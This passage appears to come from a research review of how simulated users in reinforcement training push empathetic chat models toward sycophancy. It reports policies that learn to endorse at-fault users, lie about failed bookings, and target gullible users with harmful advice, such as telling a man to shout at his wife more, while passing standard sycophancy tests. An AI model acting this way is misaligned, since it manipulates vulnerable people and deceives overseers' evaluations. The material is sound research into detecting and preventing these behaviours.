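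The policy with a thinking step also learned different skills from its demanding users. According to a separate model's ratings, it became better than the untrained model at understanding the user's emotions and identifying the underlying problem, but worse at proposing solutions. Wang and colleagues think most of its practice conversations never reached a point where the user would have welcomed advice. Difficult users can therefore narrow the range of skills a policy practises, even though designers include them to broaden it.

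None of this counts against variety, because all the users in the pool became stricter together. A designer could raise variety without raising average difficulty, for example by making some users terse and others talkative. Difficult users could also be mixed with easier ones, who would keep giving useful feedback early in training. The evolved-persona experiment mixed difficult and easier customers, but RLVER's comparison did not include a mixed pool.

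RLVER's simulated users also set the reward, so making them stricter and more reserved changed both the conversations and the scoring. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

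## Experiments that varied what simulated users want

To generalize the earlier example of compliments, suppose a share $p$ of simulated users add $a$ to the reward when the policy tells them they are right, and the rest subtract $b$. This two-type model is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes nothing else affects the reward.

If the policy cannot tell the users apart, endorsing everyone changes its average reward by

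$$p\,a-(1-p)\,b,$$

which is positive once $p$ exceeds $b/(a+b)$. With $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, this threshold is 25%. Below it, candour with everyone pays better. Above it, the policy earns more by endorsing everyone, including people who wanted criticism.

A policy that can tell the users apart earns the most reward by endorsing only the validation-seeking ones. This raises the average reward by $pa$, so adding other users to the pool shrinks the gain but never makes it negative.

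### When the policy can see who is susceptible

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the case in which users differ visibly. They built four settings in which a harmful reply can win a simulated user's approval:

| Setting | What earns approval | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to a drug | To encourage the wish |
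| Booking help | Good news about a booking, although the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training imitates the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of a chat product. A simulated user, played in most settings by the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rates the policy's replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations become thumbs-up examples, and the worst-rated sixteenth become thumbs-down examples. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) then makes the policy's text more likely in the first set and less likely in the second. Unlike DPO, KTO does not need two replies to the same message. The updated policy holds new conversations,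 and the cycle repeats. The policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases at the start, but it learned the harmful behaviours within a few rounds.

In those runs, every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable users with users who rewarded good advice. They gave the policy a short profile of each user, like the notes some chat assistants keep from earlier conversations. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to give them harmful replies while treating the other 98% appropriately.

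In two test conversations that differed only in the user's profile, a restaurant owner wrote that he had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and wanted to stop. When the profile described him as open to feedback, the policy suggested looking into the causes of his stress. When it described him as easily swayed, the policy told him to shout at his sous-chef and wife more often.

This is strong evidence that a large majority of well-behaved users does not protect a recognisable minority. It is weaker evidence about how easily a policy would recognise such users in practice, because a profile that calls someone gullible makes them easy to identify. Williams and colleagues also tried weaker cues, with half of the users gameable. In one run, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the policy learned the harmful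 behaviour even faster than with the original profiles. In other runs, they removed the profile and left only subtle differences in the first message, or none at all, so that the policy had to learn from the user's next reply. In these two conditions, about 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users. A policy that cannot reliably tell users apart can thus target some and also harm others by mistake. Williams and colleagues expect these figures to depend on the share of gameable users, as the two-type model implies.

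They also tested two defences. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. The other defence used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter could stop the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy then learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether subtitles at a film festival might be tiring. In the therapy and political settings, the policy could become consistently harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

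The settings exaggerate the incentive to hack the reward, because the booking tool always fails and risky actions consistently turn out to be enjoyable. The study also involved no real users. It therefore shows what training on approval can teach a policy, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

### When what users want is hidden

RLVER's simulated users hide their intentions, so a policy trained with them is closer to the case where every user is treated the same. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the learner's input "hidden context". A learner that can't see this context has to combine conflicting feedback, and the result depends on the form of the feedback.

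The paper proves that when feedback consists of choices between two replies, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the learner ranks replies by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, so how strongly they prefer it has little effect. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from richer families. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, although a minority of students need the information badly.

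If users give numerical scores instead of choosing between replies, a learner that predicts the scores converges on their average, which gives full weight to strong feelings. In the two-type model, with only two possible replies, training on choices would favour endorsement once more than half the users wanted it. Training on average scores would favour it once more than 25% did, because validation-seeking users feel three times as strongly as the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that averaging can lead a system to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

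RLVER's reward is a number, so a minority of users with strong wishes can in principle determine how the policy behaves with everyone. Standard GRPO weakens this effect because its scaling gives every user equal influence. If the conversations in a group differed only in endorsement, the threshold would return to 50%.

### Changing only the share of validation-seeking users

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University varied the share of validation-seeking users in real training runs. They kept RLVER's scripts and reward but set the share at 0%, 12%, 24.6% (RLVER's own mix) or 50% of the pool. The policy was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while a newer model, Qwen3.6, played the users. Training used GRPO with one fixed scale for all advantages, so stronger reactions produced larger updates. Each run lasted 100 steps of 128 conversations. They did three runs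 at each share except 12%, where they did one.

The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault and half not. The policy wrote one reply to each post, and two judge models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, classified whether the reply endorsed the poster. A reply counted as an endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs, so a reply could be warm without endorsing the poster. Two people who did not know the hypothesis labelled 150 of the replies, and on the 132 where they agreed, the judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

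Before training, the policy endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters, according to Qwen3.6. After training without validation-seeking users, it endorsed 34% to 36%. Every run that included such users ended higher. In some tests, the poster added a request for honesty, such as asking the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong. The table gives the rise in endorsement of at-fault posters, in percentage points:

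| | Qwen3.6 as judge | Gemma-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Per 10 points of share, no request | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Per 10 points of share, honesty requested | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Average of the runs at 24.6% and 50%, no request | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Average of the same runs, honesty requested | 11.1 | 15.0 |

Asking for honesty gave almost no protection. Based on Qwen3.6's labels, the request blocked 13% of the rise, with a confidence interval from −18% to 34%, so the true effect could be zero. Even before training, the request lowered the model's endorsement rate by less than four points.

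Runs with the same mix of users varied a good deal. With honesty requested, two runs with RLVER's own mix rose by 6.4 and 13.4 points, and two with 50% validation-seeking users rose by 10.6 and 20.9. The trend across all ten runs is clear, but a developer who trained only once at each share of validation-seeking users could easily rank the shares in the wrong order. Llama-3.1-8B trained with the 50% mix also rose by 18 to 22 points, but one Llama run without validation-seeking users rose by six, so the mix doesn't explain the whole increase.

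Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the effect arose simply because some policies had changed more from their starting point. Runs with more validation-seeking users changed more overall. But among policies that had changed by the same amount, the share of these users still mattered, and no Qwen policy trained without them moved by more than three points. The result was the same when the requests were worded differently. The effect also carried over from Chinese training conversations to English test posts.

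### Why the rise is gradual

The two-type model predicts a sudden switch at the threshold, whereas endorsement in these runs rose steadily with the share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula that helps to explain the difference. Let $q$ be the probability that the untrained model endorses a user, and let $\Delta$ be the average reward for endorsing minus the average reward for correcting. For light training of strength $\beta$, the change in the probability of endorsing is approximately

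$$\beta\,q\,(1-q)\,\Delta.$$

In the two-type model, $\Delta = pa-(1-p)b$, so the change increases linearly with $p$ and is zero at the threshold. Training starts to raise endorsement once $p$ exceeds the threshold, but only prolonged training would make the policy endorse everyone.

In the Tsinghua runs, endorsement stayed at its starting level when no users sought validation, but rose when 12% did. On the two-type model, this puts the threshold close to zero, far below the illustrative 25%, and means that $b$ was small, so the remaining users hardly punished endorsement. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy seldom challenged anyone during training. This likely explains the small $b$, because a group of conversations with the same user rarely contained a challenge that could be rewarded. Among training users who wanted reflection or analysis, the share whom the policy endorsed rose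 from 71% to 92%.

The user's opening message also gave the policy little information about the user's goal. A classifier that predicted the goal from that message had a balanced accuracy of 63%, compared with 50% for chance.

The factor $q(1-q)$ explains why some models are more vulnerable than others. It is 0.22 for a model that endorses 34% of at-fault users and 0.02 for one that endorses 2%, so the same reward would move the first model about eleven times as far. If a policy already rarely endorses at-fault users, light training has little of that behavior to amplify.

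Rewards that favour agreement also arise without simulated users. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, the models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of many replies increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

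They conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worse when people rate replies to their own questions, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. If they are right, a simulated user who both tells the story and scores the reply is an especially risky source of reward.

### Discrimination and criterion

A policy can endorse more at-fault people because it has become worse at recognising fault, or because it needs less reason to endorse anyone. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations with signal detection theory, which researchers also use to study how people pick out faint sounds. Let $H$ be the share of blameless posters whom the policy endorses and $F$ the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses. The function $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$. Then

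$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big].$$

Discrimination, $d'$, measures how differently the policy treats the two groups. The criterion, $c$, measures the policy's threshold for endorsing anyone, so a lower value means it endorses more readily.

The untrained model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones. Since $z(0.61)\approx 0.28$ and $z(0.34)\approx -0.41$, its discrimination ($d'$) was about 0.69 and its criterion about 0.07. Measured with Qwen3.6's labels, raising the share of validation-seeking users from 0% to 50% lowered the criterion by 0.46 and raised $d'$ by 0.12. Applied to the untrained model, these changes give endorsement rates of about 79% for blameless posters and 50% for at-fault ones. If the policy had instead become worse at telling the two groups apart, the rate for at-fault posters could have risen to 50% while the rate for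 blameless ones stayed at 61%, reducing $d'$ to 0.28.

Gemma-4's labels lead to the same conclusion, with a larger fall in the criterion (0.69) and no clear change in discrimination. The policy had lowered its threshold for everyone but was still at least as good at telling the groups apart.

This is arguably an improvement for blameless posters, since more of them hear that they did nothing wrong, but it is worse for at-fault posters and the people they have wronged. A simple accuracy score would not show this tradeoff. If endorsing a blameless poster and withholding endorsement from an at-fault one both count as correct, the rates above give an accuracy of 63.5% before training and about 64.5% after it.

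"At fault" here means that Reddit users thought so after reading one side of a dispute, and some of their verdicts are surely unfair. Unfair verdicts matter less for the main result, because it compares how the policies' replies to the same posts changed.

### A judge that does not know the goal

The emotion score comes from a simulated user with private wants. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a rating from an outside judge, Qwen3.6. The judge rated the whole conversation without access to the user's script or the emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement.

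When a judge's ratings replaced the emotion score as the reward, most of the effect remained. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, policies trained with 50% validation-seeking users endorsed them 13.1 points more often than policies trained without such users, compared with 17.4 points under the emotion score. The judge's instructions did not cause the increase, because endorsement stayed at its starting level when the pool contained no validation-seeking users. A better explanation is that users' reactions influenced the judge's ratings. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the emotion scores, so a user who was pleased to hear they were right probably raised both.

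### Telling the policy what the user wants

Zhang and colleagues then told the policy each user's goal during training, in its instructions or in the user's opening message. They kept the share of validation-seeking users at 24.6%.

As in the therapy experiment, the policy now mostly targeted those users. When the stated goal was validation, it endorsed at least 96% of posters, whether or not they were at fault. For other stated goals, it endorsed at-fault posters less often than the untrained model did, by 5 to 31 points depending on the run, as measured with Qwen3.6. Some spillover remained, since the policy endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty about three points more often than before training.

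When the policy knew the user's goal, it endorsed different users, but its endorsements were no more accurate. It reassured users who wanted reassurance, regardless of what they had done. Zhang and colleagues present these runs as a diagnosis rather than a remedy, because most real users don't announce such a goal.

It is still unclear what kind of cue a policy needs to learn to target certain users. In one run, an arbitrary tag marked each type of user, and the policy did not learn to target. In the therapy experiment, the policy did learn to target using an arbitrary favourite colour. The run with tags is only weak evidence that cues must have a meaning, because the policy in that run also learned a different way of earning reward.

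The Reddit test has a related gap. It covers only a single reply, so it doesn't measure whether a policy that starts by endorsing everyone becomes more candid once a user shows that they want criticism. The high endorsement rate among training users who wanted reflection suggests that this seldom happened.

### Evaluations that missed the change

Standard tests gave almost no warning. Zhang and colleagues ran several on policies whose endorsement of at-fault posters had risen by 6 to 25 points:

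| Test | Result for the trained Qwen policies |
|---|---|
| ELEPHANT's validation measure | Between 8.4 points below and 1.8 above the untrained model |
| SycophancyEval, which tests whether a model gives in to users' mistaken beliefs | Within about 4 points of the untrained model |
| EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence | 48 to 58, compared with 50.3 before training, in no order by share |

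ELEPHANT's measure missed the rise because it counts warmth as validation. Most replies that comforted the poster while pointing out their fault already counted as validating, so replacing one with a plain endorsement hardly changed the score. Tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harm in Williams and colleagues' experiments too. A policy that misbehaves only with certain users will pass any test that leaves those users out. Their most harmful policies often scored no worse than the original model, and the policy trained with 2% gameable users was indistinguishable from it on these tests. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but didn't make the therapy replies much safer.

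Adversarial users do not necessarily expose the problem either. The stress test by S K and colleagues includes users who press for unconditional validation, and it penalises formulaic replies. The RLVER model had a higher final score than the comparable untrained model and detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often, and none of its conversations collapsed. But it scored no better than the untrained model at tracking users' emotional states. S K and colleagues limit their conclusions to this family of simulators and caution against reading the results as evidence of understanding or readiness for clinical use.

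These results do not rule out that the policy became more willing to endorse users, because the test does not measure whether the user deserved the reassurance. Better detection of hidden intentions could even help a policy identify which users to flatter.

#### Released models

Zhang and colleagues also tested empathy models released by other teams, including the three RLVER models described earlier. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their base models did, according to both judges. The increase was largest for Kardia-R1, from 30% to 64% by Qwen3.6's labels. For the GRPO version of RLVER without thinking, the increase was only 3.1 points by Qwen3.6's labels and 5.6 by Gemma-4's.

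Before running this test, the researchers had publicly predicted that both MINT-4B and this version of RLVER would show the effect. The prediction failed because MINT-4B's rate fell by 0.4 points under one judge and rose by 2.6 under the other. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the controlled runs, since each released model differs from its base in training data, reward and algorithm as well as in its users. They show that the pattern is common among such models but can't show that the user mix caused it.

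The controlled runs establish the cause only in a narrow setting. They used one family of simulators and mostly one small policy, and the result requires a simulator that gives higher rewards to the replies validation-seeking users prefer. No one has tested whether the same shift would occur with real users, stronger models or other subjects.

### What a mixed pool can protect against

When users' wishes are hidden, mixing users who want different things limits how much the policy learns to endorse people who are at fault. Based on the slopes that Zhang and colleagues measured, cutting the share of validation-seeking users from 50% to RLVER's 24.6% should lower this endorsement by about 8 to 11 points. Removing these users kept endorsement from rising, but the policy still endorsed about a third of at-fault posters, as it had before training. The other users did not make it more candid, even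 though many wanted criticism or reflection.

When the assistant can see what each user wants, mixing different users in training protects most of them but not the susceptible minority. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations is closer to this case than RLVER is. A developer might therefore find no problem when training with anonymous users, then find one after adding memory and training on feedback from users the assistant remembers.

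Zhang and colleagues suggest adding users who reward being challenged, but they did not test this. The two-type model gives a rough estimate of how many such users would be needed to cancel the gain from endorsement. Suppose 24.6% of users add 0.3 to the reward for endorsement and the rest are indifferent, so that endorsing everyone gains 0.074 on average. If each new user subtracts 0.3 for endorsement, they would need to make up another 24.6% of the pool. If each subtracts only 0.1, they would need to make up 74%, leaving almost no indifferent users.

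Some of RLVER's existing users valued being challenged, but the policy could not learn this because it hardly ever challenged them. Adding more such users would probably help only if something also led the policy to try challenging people, such as earlier training on conversations in which a challenge went well.

Training could also overcorrect. Simulated users who reward any challenge would make the policy less ready to endorse anyone, including the blameless, and the untrained model already withheld endorsement from 39% of blameless posters. A more promising design would state in each script who was at fault, and have the user reward candour when they were in the wrong and support when they were not. The policy would then earn more reward by telling the two situations apart, which it did not learn to do with either hidden or stated goals.

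The closest existing evidence comes from penalties added to the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right amount stops training from increasing such agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and they have not tried it in a full training run. Zhang and colleagues tried other penalties, including one that depended on whether the user was at fault. An early version of that penalty made training collapse. A later version removed the extra endorsement in one run, reduced it in another and had no effect in a third, although it preserved deserved reassurance better than a penalty on all endorsement. Scripts that reward candour only when it is due may be just as unreliable, so developers using them would need to train several times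 and test each policy on people who were in the wrong.
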